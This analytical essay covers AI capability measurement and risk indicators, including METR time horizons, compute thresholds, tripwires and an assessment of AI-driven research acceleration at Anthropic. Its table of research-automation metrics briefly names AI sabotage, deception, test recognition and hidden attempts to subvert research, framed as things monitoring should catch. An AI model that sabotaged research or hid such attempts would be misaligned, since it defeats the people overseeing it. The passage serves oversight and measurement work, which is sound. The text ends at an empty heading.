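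The wide error margins explain some of this, and at the 80% success rate the step was only about 40% as large as everything before it. But the problem is more general, because each doubling of task length adds as much as everything before it. The doubling may be real, but it seems implausible that capability itself grew by the same multiple.

Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, used METR's own data to reach the opposite conclusion about the trend. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 record-setting models, in untransformed minutes, and placed its inflection point, where growth starts to slow, on 6 June 2025. The curve's average squared error was 27, against 340 for METR's exponential.

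Much of that advantage comes from the choice of axis. Errors measured in minutes come mostly from the few models with the longest horizons. METR fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a 10% error counts the same for GPT-2 as for GPT-5. On a logarithmic axis, an S-curve of this kind bends downward from the start and has no inflection point. Ge and colleagues note that the two fits minimize different errors, and say they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own.

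Later results have fit the simple S-curve badly. The curve levels off at twice its height at the inflection point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on the version of METR's tasks used in the paper, so the ceiling was probably below 5 hours. METR later estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval starting at 5 hours.

Their second model multiplies two S-curves, one for basic ability and one for reasoning, and puts the reasoning curve's inflection point in June 2026. A product of several S-curves can look exponential for as long as new techniques keep arriving. The fit to past data can't show whether they will, because that depends on research.

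### Did progress really speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI reports that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. It also found that progress sped up on METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics tests. Lewis suggests that all three measures may share the same distortion, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it would normally be.

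The many new benchmarks released from 2024 onward concentrated on mathematics, coding and multi-step problems, which are what reasoning models do best. If the mix of tests shifted toward reasoning, a model that was good at it would score higher on the index even if broader progress had continued at the same pace. Lewis calculated that benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep, on average, as those of older benchmarks.

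METR's collection also combines different kinds of task, with 66 very short software tasks alongside longer ones. A long task usually requires a model to get many steps right in a row. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time would finish a 50-step task 36% of the time, while a model at 99% would finish it 61% of the time. Small improvements per step therefore produce much larger gains on long tasks. Because METR fits a single curve to short and long tasks together, steady improvement could look faster once models moved on to the long ones. They did so when they were completing about a quarter of the tasks, which is roughly where the trend bends.

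Other details fit this account. In the mathematics index, the only component from before 2024 has a slope 30% to 40% lower than the newer ones. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark, so it doesn't join old tests to new ones. But the WeirdML result also fits the rival explanation, that companies sped up progress on the skills they trained for and did not train for WeirdML's conditions. Lewis calls his analysis far from conclusive. The newer tests may distinguish models better, in which case the steeper slopes they get in the ECI would be correct. Older tests may also have low estimated slopes because most of the models tested on them scored close to 100%.

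Scores on one unchanged test help a little in judging how fast AI is improving. On a mock version of a mathematics competition, Epoch AI lists 1% for GPT-4 from March 2023 and 23% for Gemini 1.5 Pro from September 2024. Less than three months later, OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 73%. A changing mix of benchmarks can't explain that jump, so a real acceleration in competition mathematics is likely. But Lewis would expect reasoning models to do especially well on this kind of test, so the jump is weak evidence about progress in AI generally.

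Several other analyses could help show whether the acceleration is real or an artifact. One reader of Lewis's post proposed calculating the ECI using only benchmarks that existed before each model. Researchers could also use only benchmarks with similar slopes, or examine the trend within METR's longer tasks alone. If the acceleration persisted, a real speed-up would be more likely. If it disappeared, an artifact would be more likely, but the result could be misleading because discarding data also makes a real change harder to detect. Recent models already score near the maximum on older benchmarks, and older models solve very few of METR's long tasks. The best evidence would probably come from running both old and new models on a large new test with a wide range of difficulty.

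Random noise can also look like an acceleration. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested its detection method on simulated data with no acceleration, and the method falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, the method estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast in April 2024, just short of the paper's threshold of a twofold change. The paper recommends using the method to flag possible accelerations for further investigation.

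### The case for using the scales anyway

One commenter on Lewis's post said that nearly everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another argued that the ECI and the time horizon express the same thing in different units, which is close to Lewis's own view. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, capability scores accounted for 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The best models gained 0.55 units a year on the paper's original scale, which corresponds to a 7.6-fold increase in time horizon. Linear growth in capability scores therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, so people who argue over which shape is right may not disagree about the models.

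*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* defends the ECI on practical grounds. It grants that a single number oversimplifies, but reports that the index gives plausible rankings and useful forecasts. Epoch AI also found that benchmarks tend to agree, with a median correlation of 0.79 between tests in the same category and 0.68 between tests in different ones. A commenter on Epoch AI's announcement of the index preferred it to the time horizon because it draws on far more varied data. The commenter also thought that if AI progress were linear, the ECI would be more likely to show a straight line than the logarithm of the time horizon would. Another commenter replied that a time horizon has a concrete meaning, while an ECI score is useful only for comparisons.

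A scale can also make good predictions without measuring a true underlying quantity. One reader compared AI measurement with temperature: two thermometers that work on different physical principles can agree at the freezing and boiling points of water and disagree in between, yet engineers still use such readings to predict, for example, how much fuel a home needs for heating. Such a scale can be tested by whether its predictions come true, and the ECI passes a version of this test. Its capability scores predicted the time horizons of models the paper had set aside better than most individual benchmarks could. Lewis accepts the comparison with early thermometers but notes that AI has few fixed points like freezing and boiling for checking a scale.

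He thinks economic figures are perhaps the least bad alternative, since a dollar of revenue is at least a unit people care about. But a true ratio scale does not make extrapolation safe. A commenter who liked revenue as a measure noted that if the trend continued, Anthropic's revenue would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

Rankings hold up best against Lewis's criticism, provided the gap between models is large. When models are close, their order can depend on the measure chosen. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49* reports that Opus 4.5 held the record for time horizon at the 50% success rate. At 80%, its horizon was 27 minutes, shorter than the 32 minutes of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

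Predictions can also be tested without settling what capability is, as long as they stay on the scale that produced them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* extended its trend to forecast a time horizon of 17 weeks in October 2028, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Researchers with long enough tasks could check that forecast. Likewise, it is fair to say that the best ECI score has risen more than twice as fast since reasoning models arrived. But concluding that AI itself is improving more than twice as fast requires an interval scale of capability, which the ECI provides only if its assumptions hold.

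The same goes for claims that capability is growing exponentially, that it has hit a wall, or that one new model was a bigger leap than another. Lewis allows some rough comparisons of size, because people can often judge very unequal gaps without a scale. Most people would agree that the gap in democracy between the United States and North Korea is wider than the gap between Iceland and the United States. Similarly, one can be confident that AI advanced more between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5 than between Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, whatever the difference in minutes.

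## When does a trend become a risk indicator?

A trend is a risk indicator if it has a stated link to some harm and a change in it should change what someone does. Many carefully measured trends fall short of that. A ten-point rise in the ECI, for example, gives a government no particular reason to prepare for computer crime rather than biological weapons. Five questions help to separate useful indicators from the rest:

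- Is there a causal link to a named harm? Someone should be able to explain, step by step, how a higher value makes that harm more likely.
- Does the measurement come before the harm, with enough time to respond? A count of deaths from engineered viruses could be perfectly accurate and still come too late.
- Is the error small enough to act on? A range that runs from "safe for a year" to "already dangerous" doesn't help anyone decide.
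- Is the measure hard to game?
- Has anyone committed to respond at a stated value?

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses a shorter list of criteria: the test is unsaturated, the research community has validated it, and it bears on a risk. These criteria help in choosing a test, but a test can meet all three and still not affect anyone's decisions.

Gaming matters because a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target, a problem known as Goodhart's law. *How to game the METR plot* notes that developers are trying to improve on the kinds of task METR uses. Their models may really get better at those tasks, but the tasks then become a poorer guide to the models' other abilities. A safety threshold can create the opposite incentive. Companies want high scores to show customers, but if a high score triggers expensive safeguards, a company gains from a low one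 and has less reason to test its model thoroughly.

### How much warning would a threshold give?

Suppose a government decides that any model with a 50% time horizon of 40 hours needs stronger safeguards, and the best current model has a horizon of 16 hours. Both numbers are invented. If the trend continues, the warning time is:

days left = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ current horizon)

The horizon has to grow 2.5-fold, or about 1.32 doublings, to reach the threshold. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 130.8 days, before rounding, for the period since 2023. At that rate, the horizon would reach the threshold in 173 days. At the 196.5-day doubling time of the longer trend since 2019, it would take 260 days.

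Uncertainty about the current horizon makes a bigger difference. The table uses the interval METR gave for Claude Mythos Preview, 8.5 to 55 hours.

| True horizon today | Doubling every 131 days | Doubling every 196 days |
|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 292 days left | 439 days left |
| 16 hours | 173 days left | 260 days left |
| 55 hours | passed about 60 days ago | passed about 90 days ago |

The government can't tell which row applies, so it may have most of a year or no time at all. Testing uses up some of the warning time, because METR needs at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, and publication can come much later. Progress also comes in jumps, because companies release models one at a time. A jump as large as the one between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 would take the best model from 16 hours to 36.

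If the safeguards take a year to build, work should start earlier, when the horizon reaches about 5.8 hours if it is growing at the faster rate, or 11 hours at the slower one. A cautious government could also act as soon as the top of the interval reaches 40 hours, and accept more false alarms.

### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have mostly chosen a quantity that is easier to count, the amount of computation used to train a model. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Its developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model and reduce the risks. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10²⁶ operations.

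Training compute is a timely indicator. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that large training runs require months of planning and reserved hardware, so a company knows roughly how much compute it will use before the model exists. The company can also measure the amount fairly precisely. This is harder for outsiders because many frontier companies stopped disclosing the figure in 2024, although EU law requires some disclosure.

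The link between compute and harm is much weaker. More compute tends to make a model better at many things, and a legal threshold based on operations does not distinguish a model that is good at virology from one that is good at poetry. The relationship also changes over time. If researchers halved the compute needed for a given ability every year, matching a model that once required 10²⁵ operations would take an eighth as many after three years, well below the threshold. If the largest training runs started at the threshold and grew fivefold each year, they would reach 125 times the threshold over the same period. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models while covering more and more ordinary ones.

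Companies can also improve a model's performance without a larger training run, by giving it more time to answer or by training it on a stronger model's outputs. They often have commercial reasons to do this, so a compute threshold can become less effective even if no one is trying to evade it. Compute thresholds are probably most useful for deciding which models to test more closely. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats them as one tool alongside capability thresholds, which would trigger stronger security or a halt in development if a model could, for example, replicate autonomously.

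### Tripwires

A tripwire is a capability that triggers a response agreed in advance. *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) describes this response as an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, the company must have protections Y in place or delay the model. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had all published fairly detailed policies of this type by the end of 2024.

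Karnofsky looks for capabilities that could appear fairly soon and could cause enormous damage, meaning a real chance of losses above $100 billion or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion. The protections must also be hard to build. If a cheap fix would remove the risk, a company should simply apply the fix. He proposes six tripwires:

- advising a non-expert well enough to make and release a chemical or biological weapon
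- bringing modest state weapons programs up to the level of the best experts
- making professional persuasion far cheaper for each person persuaded
- bringing a modest state's hacking operations up to the level of the top intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it

The causal link is explicit here, but measurement is harder. When he wrote, most tests were much easier than the feared task. A model that cannot answer basic questions about pathogens is unlikely to guide an amateur through making one, so failure is reassuring. Once models pass, that reassurance is gone, but the results still don't clearly show danger, because producing a weapon takes much more than answering questions. This had happened with hacking by early 2026, when Chan and colleagues report that Claude Opus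 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's hacking tests.

Karnofsky therefore suggests "limit evals", the hardest tests that anyone could run in practice. For biological weapons, novices might attempt laboratory tasks as difficult as those needed to make a weapon, but with a harmless microbe, some with the AI's help and some without. For persuasion, professionals could use AI to design a campaign, and a randomized experiment could compare its cost per changed vote with that of canvassing or television advertising. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but no further practical test could show that, so he argues that the company should act as if the model had it.

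In biology, the tests that are easier to run are not enough to judge risk. According to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, leading models score about 52% on a virology test on which human experts average about 22%. But the paper describes the evidence on how much models actually help with biological attacks as ambiguous and uneven across the stages of an attack. It rates trials with expert participants as the most relevant to risk, though they aren't standardized. Repeatable tests tend to measure the harm less directly, while realistic tests are slow and their results are hard to compare.

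Tripwire policies specify who will respond, but that is usually the company whose product is at stake. The company writes the threshold, runs most of the tests and pays for any delay. Vague wording gives it more room to decide whether the threshold has been crossed. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement is an effect equivalent to giving every researcher a "highly performant mid-career research engineer assistant", which honest evaluators could easily interpret differently. A tripwire also applies to one model at a time, so it can miss harms that build up through many actors' choices.

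### Measuring the automation of AI research

The last of Karnofsky's tripwires is AI that speeds up AI research, which could bring all the others closer. Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking it. Some concern how much of the research AI does, and others what they call the oversight gap, the difference between how much human oversight the work needs and how much it gets.

| Metric | What it could detect | Main weakness |
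|---|---|---|
| 1. Scores on AI research tasks | AI becoming able to do the research, and safety tasks lagging behind | Test tasks are tidier than real research |
| 2. Trials of people, AI and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the results | Expensive, and depends on who takes part |
| 3. Staged sabotage by an AI | How much of it the company's monitoring catches | Doesn't show whether AI would try it unprompted |
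| 4. Misalignment tests | Tendencies to deceive, sabotage or cheat | Models may recognize a test |
| 5. Compute needed for a fixed score | Faster improvement in methods | The cause may not be AI |
| 6. Staff surveys | Which teams AI is helping most | People misjudge their own productivity |
| 7. AI's role in major decisions | AI influence over training runs and releases | Staff may understate it |
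| 8. Researchers' use of time | A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI | Privacy, and mental effort is invisible |
| 9. Defects in AI-produced work | Errors that get past reviewers | Defects can be hard to define or find |
| 10. Real attempts by AI to subvert research | A growing need for oversight | AI may hide its attempts |
| 11. Number and performance of researchers | Fewer people to do or oversee research | Hiring changes for many reasons |
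| 12. How compute is divided | More use of AI inside the company | Companies may sort their uses differently |
| 13. Compute's share of research spending | Machines replacing labor | Chip prices and larger training runs also affect it |
| 14. What AI may do without approval | Authority passing from people to AI | Practice may differ from the written rules |

The metrics work better in combination. AI involvement in important decisions may be harmless if the AI's work is reliable, and a rising number of defects matters less if people check everything. A rise in both AI involvement and defects would be more concerning.

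Many risk indicators lag because they record automation that has already happened. They may also miss the most important change. If AI did every step of a research project except choosing its direction, and a person needed six months for that, the project would still take at least six months. Automating that last human step could then speed up research enormously while hardly changing the measured share of automated work. Scores on research tasks give earlier warning, but nobody knows how to convert them into a date.

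Anthropic has begun publishing some measurements of this kind. Globaia, which charts AI trends, reports that Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task. Claude led 1% of this work in March 2026 and 26% in August. Leading a task meant doing most of it, with a person approving the result. No part of the work was fully automated. Claude also produced the ratings, but they matched staff ratings exactly 59% of the time, compared with 35% for two staff members rating the same task. In one week of July, 6% of the company's research compute went to safety, not counting work that helped capabilities as much as safety.

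Companies collect nearly all of these data themselves, and Chan and colleagues note that a company might understate its automation for fear of government intervention. They want independent groups to check the results and governments to set up confidential reporting for the sensitive ones. The metrics also can't trigger a response until they have thresholds. Nobody has said what should happen when Claude leads 50% of the work, although Anthropic has a separate threshold for the overall pace of progress.

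### Risk clocks

The Doomsday Clock combines many dangers into one number, the seconds or minutes left before midnight, which stands for global catastrophe. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a Chicago publication and advocacy group, created it in 1947 to warn of nuclear war. According to Mint's *What is the Doomsday clock?* (2026), the physicist and editor Eugene Rabinowitch set the clock himself until his death in 1973. Since 2008 a board of specialists in nuclear technology, climate science and security has set it, after consulting other experts, including eight Nobel laureates. In January 2026 the board moved it from 89 to 85 seconds before midnight, the closest ever, citing AI along with nuclear weapons, climate change and failing international cooperation.

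IMD, a business school in Switzerland, runs an *AI Safety Clock*, on which midnight is the point at which AI systems outside human control could cause significant harm. Its staff follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and consider how sophisticated and autonomous AI is, how well it can act in the physical world, and what regulators are doing. They combine this data with expert opinion. IMD's outline of its methodology lists these inputs but gives no formula for converting them into minutes. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight in September 2024. IMD moved it to 20 minutes a year later (IMD, 2025) and to 18 minutes in March 2026 (IMD, 2026), citing autonomous AI agents and military uses, among other things.

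Both clocks record judgments. The news feeds behind IMD's clock are real data, but a different panel could read the same feeds and choose 12 minutes or 25, and no observation would show which was right. Extrapolating the clock's movement is meaningless because the minutes don't form an interval scale. For example, IMD's clock moved 11 minutes in its first 18 months, and a straight line would reach midnight around the late summer of 2028, but that wouldn't be a forecast of anything. Comparing the two clocks is also meaningless because they count down to different things.

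Critics of the Doomsday Clock call it a subjective stunt and worry about crying wolf, as The Telegraph India's *Ticking Closer Towards Apocalypse* reports. Faster, Please!'s *The Doomsday Clock is a myth machine* argues that the clock follows elite anxiety at least as closely as danger, since it moved away from midnight in the 1960s despite several nuclear near-misses. This isn't conclusive, because overall risk can fall during a decade that includes near-misses. The clock's keepers describe it as a call to action, not a prediction, and IMD makes a similar disclaimer. A clock may work quite well for publicizing a panel's opinion, but it fails on most counts as an indicator because the harm it covers is broad, its error is unknown, and nobody has committed to act when it reaches 60 seconds to midnight.

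### From a capability to a probability of harm

Even a perfect measure of capability would leave out access, intent and safeguards. An analyst would also need to know which targets are exposed and how bad a successful attack would be. In the simplest models, these combine by multiplication:

expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose 100 criminal groups each try an attack twice a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs $1 million. The expected damage is $10 million a year. If AI attracts another 50 groups, lets each group try three times a year, and raises the success rate to 8%, the expected damage rises to $36 million. The total more than triples even though no single factor doubles. Better defenses that brought the success rate back to 5% would cut the damage to $22.5 million. A capability test might detect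 only the change in the success rate.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of this type, each for a different kind of cyberattack. They first used past cases and threat reports to estimate the damage with little or no AI. For one model, nine cybersecurity experts then estimated how each factor would change if AI reached given scores on two hacking benchmarks. The experts discussed their disagreements and estimated again. Language models playing the part of experts supplied estimates on a larger scale, and one human expert looked for implausible values. Finally, a computer drew thousands of random combinations from the estimates to produce a range for the total damage.

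In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase across the scenarios. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about the chance of success, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks got harder. The simulated experts predicted less total risk than the humans and were more certain, so if the humans were right, the simulated experts underestimated the risk and were too confident. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. For now the models are more useful for showing where experts disagree and which missing measurement would help most.

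Models like these can be Bayesian networks, diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) proposes using such networks to set risk thresholds. If a new test showed that AI had become better at writing malicious code, analysts could update that part of the network and see how much the overall risk changed. Regulators could then set a limit on expected harm, instead of guessing which benchmark score is too high.

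### Are such probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published by AI as Normal Technology in 2024, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability in three ways, and that all three fail for human extinction caused by AI. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but there are no past cases of AI causing human extinction. Astronomers can calculate the risk of a large asteroid impact from physics and the frequency of small ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development. The third way is personal judgment, and forecasters' judgments differ widely. In a months-long forecasting tournament in 2022, the median estimate of the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with strong forecasting records.

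A good record on ordinary forecasts would not settle who is right, because it reveals little about skill with very rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the other was better. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that a trend based on deaths from AI so far would probably suggest a tiny risk of extinction, but would describe today's technology rather than the future systems people worry about.

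The critics' objection is weaker for the cyberattack models, which start from crimes that happen every year and whose estimates can be checked against later losses. The critics also accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects. Their objection applies more the further a model moves from recorded events toward an unprecedented catastrophe.

Molly Hickman, who works for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that probabilities make people accountable, because others can see who predicts AI progress well. That is a good reason to state beliefs as numbers, but it doesn't answer the point about rare events. Ajeya Cotra replied differently in 2026 on her blog Planned Obsolescence. She sympathizes with the demand for scientific evidence, and expects that looser standards would be more likely to produce vaccine bans than thoughtful AI rules. But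 science can be slow. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and the first report of the UN's climate panel came 94 years later. Cotra thinks AI is moving too fast to wait that long, and hopes researchers can agree on enough facts in time to justify serious technical standards.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. One reader asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high. Choosing a tripwire also involves a judgment about this disputed risk, even though a company can promise to act on a capability without stating any probability of disaster. If safeguards cost $1 billion and the catastrophe would cost $100 billion, the safeguards pay for themselves only if they lower its probability by more than one percentage point. Whoever decides that they are worth buying has roughly estimated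 that probability, even without stating it.

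## Has AI-driven acceleration at Anthropic crossed the company's own threshold?

The overall pace of AI progress has been tested more thoroughly than any other trajectory used as a risk indicator. Anthropic set a threshold for it in advance and reported in August 2026 that the pace was still below it. METR then spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated that the pace was almost exactly at the threshold.

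### Two years of progress in one

The threshold is part of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. As with Karnofsky's tripwire for AI research, the concern is that faster progress would bring other dangers closer. Anthropic would cross the threshold if its models became able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI caused a "dramatic acceleration" in progress.

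METR's assessment is relevant to the second of these. Under the wording in force since 8 July 2026, a dramatic acceleration has occurred if "we observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities. The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to research and the fastest rate it has seen without them over at least three generations of models. It must also be "plausible that this doubling is substantially attributable to" the automation of research or engineering, rather than extra staff or computing power, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

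Anthropic illustrates the doubling by starting from a normal year, in which compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in compute, so two years of progress in one would be worth an 81-fold increase. If compute still grew only threefold, doubling overall progress would require algorithms to become 27 times as efficient that year, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

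The July revision clarified that steady or slowing progress does not meet the threshold, even if progress would be much slower without AI. Anthropic excluded this case because AI's help might only keep offsetting a slowdown from other causes. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system helps to build a better one. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

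In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued, based partly on a staff survey, that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and found the evidence inadequate. The survey had too few respondents, its answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it. METR still agreed with the conclusion, because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field, suggested that Opus 4.6 was not capable enough. Outsiders could not have checked everything in the report the same way, since METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that it relied substantially on non-public evidence.

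Benzinga (2026) reported that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic added to its products and systems, and that AI had made research significantly faster. Anthropic did not yet believe that the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI, but by August it was less confident in that judgment because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated.

### What METR saw and concluded

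METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November, after working with the company from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a blog post that quotes the assessment at length, lists what METR could see. It included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models
- the history of improvements in training methods
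- training compute in many areas
- staff numbers, and which people had contributed to which advances
- the amount of code written and the amount spent on running AI agents
- internal surveys, and documents about research that AI had done autonomously

METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on agreed topics that excluded the most sensitive ones. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to provide relevant information.

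The main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. According to METR, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR's plainer summary that Anthropic appears to have made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as between October 2023 and October 2025.

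Taking the other evidence into account as well, most of the METR staff who worked on the project now think that, as of October 2026, Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate applies only to tasks with clear instructions and a clear measure of success, and METR is less certain about broader work.

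METR had thought a marked acceleration would be surprising. Research usually yields diminishing returns, and much of the progress in AI comes from using more compute, so a company would probably need a large increase in something else to double its pace. METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, so AI's own contribution is a leading candidate, but evidence that progress sped up does not by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI had already found an acceleration in public models that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, and a new training method can speed up progress even if people do all the research.

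### Did progress really double?

Estimates of the speed-up differ mainly in which models they include and how they treat one unusually large training run.

| Estimate | Speed-up over the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card (September 2026) | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR, from AECI scores | 1.9 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, from the private data behind Anthropic's August report | 1.97 |
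| METR, overall judgment | about 2 (plausibly 1.3 to 3) |
| Toby Ord, allowing for one large training run | 1.4 |

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure from the AECI is higher than the one in Haiku's system card (the technical report published with the model) because METR included newer, unreleased models.

The philosopher Toby Ord gives the lowest estimate. Rodriguez's *AI is now building AI twice as fast* describes his argument that Claude Mythos came from a much bigger training run than its predecessors, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. If Anthropic's models used to gain 10 points a year and then gained 19, but 5 of the 19 came from the jump, the remaining 14 would be only 1.4 times the old rate. The finding that compute growth did not speed up doesn't fully answer this argument, because compute can grow at a steady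 average rate and still arrive in large steps.

If progress jumped only once, later models' scores should rise at the old rate from a higher starting point, whereas a lasting acceleration should make them rise faster. thezvi thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the usual pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out. That is an argument against a return to the old pace, but it doesn't show that the new pace is 1.9 times the old one rather than 1.4. A handful of models released or trained within a year can't separate those figures very well.

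AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied differently to Ord, pointing out that the test scores are just the part of the evidence that Anthropic did not redact, and not the main reason for METR's conclusion. METR says the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. Shlegeris's reply is reasonable, but outsiders who accept it must rely on evidence they can't examine instead of a number they can. METR's own checks are more helpful. Rodriguez reports that METR repeated the analysis with different statistical methods, with different benchmarks, and with some models left out, and that almost every version still gave a speed-up of about two.

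All of these versions compare Anthropic with its own past, so a slow baseline period would exaggerate the speed-up. METR accepts that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. If a fair baseline were 20% higher, a measured speed-up of 1.9 would fall to about 1.6. This matters because the policy requires a comparison with the fastest sustained progress Anthropic has seen without significant AI help.

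Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, and a company that is behind can often progress quickly by adopting ideas that already work elsewhere. METR agrees that this could explain the difference, but says it could also be that Anthropic's models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' were. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the question using public data. According to Rodriguez, he expected to cast doubt on METR's result but was convinced by it. His check is useful because it doesn't depend on Anthropic's private data, but that also means it can't cover the unreleased models that raised METR's estimate.

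The AECI could overstate or understate AI's progress. It focuses on tasks that are easy to mark, and AI may have improved faster at these than at real work. But METR found signs that the index had sometimes grown more slowly than real-world effects. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where AI's test scores have not started rising much faster, even though AI is now solving problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

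The August risk report is harder to reconcile with METR's findings. Anthropic said in the report that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's private numbers. METR also compared the public report with a private version. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

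Although 1.97 is less than 2, no available method could tell the two apart. A reader told only "less than a factor of 2" might picture 1.3 or 1.5, and would not know how close Anthropic was to its threshold. Anthropic's figure and METR's 1.9 may also measure different things. If Benzinga's description is right, Anthropic was comparing research with AI to research without it, while METR's figure compares recent progress with earlier progress.

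### How much of the speed-up did AI cause?

METR estimates that about 80% of the current speed-up comes from Anthropic's use of AI in its research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. The share has grown over time, and METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Rodriguez says a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

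The timing gives some support to the idea that AI is the cause. The line bends around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. One researcher told METR that colleagues were finding promising directions because they could "spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks". But the timing is only weak evidence, because many other things happened in the AI industry that autumn.

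AI could still be the main cause of the acceleration even though Anthropic reports that Claude led only 1% of the company's work on its models in March 2026, five months after the bend. METR attributes the acceleration mostly to AI assisting people, with few fully autonomous contributions so far. A researcher who directs Claude all day might work much faster even if Claude never leads a project. AI might also explain little of the acceleration in the first few months and most of it after that, but the public evidence isn't enough to determine how AI's share changed.

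The 80% figure also affects whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. Suppose the pace of progress used to be 1 and is now 2, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI, the pace would be 1.2. Research acceleration, the pace with AI divided by the pace without it, would be 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

On these figures, Anthropic is progressing twice as fast as it used to, but not twice as fast as it would without AI. The policy appears to require both. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one to meet both conditions, which is within the range METR considers plausible but well above its central estimate. Anthropic's August statement and METR's 1.97 could therefore both be correct.

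This calculation treats AI's contribution as additive, but AI may multiply the value of other improvements. It also covers only the pace that Anthropic can observe now. The policy refers to a doubling that Anthropic can "observe or expect", so the company could cross the threshold based on what it expects from its next models.

### Why twelvefold productivity does not mean twelvefold progress

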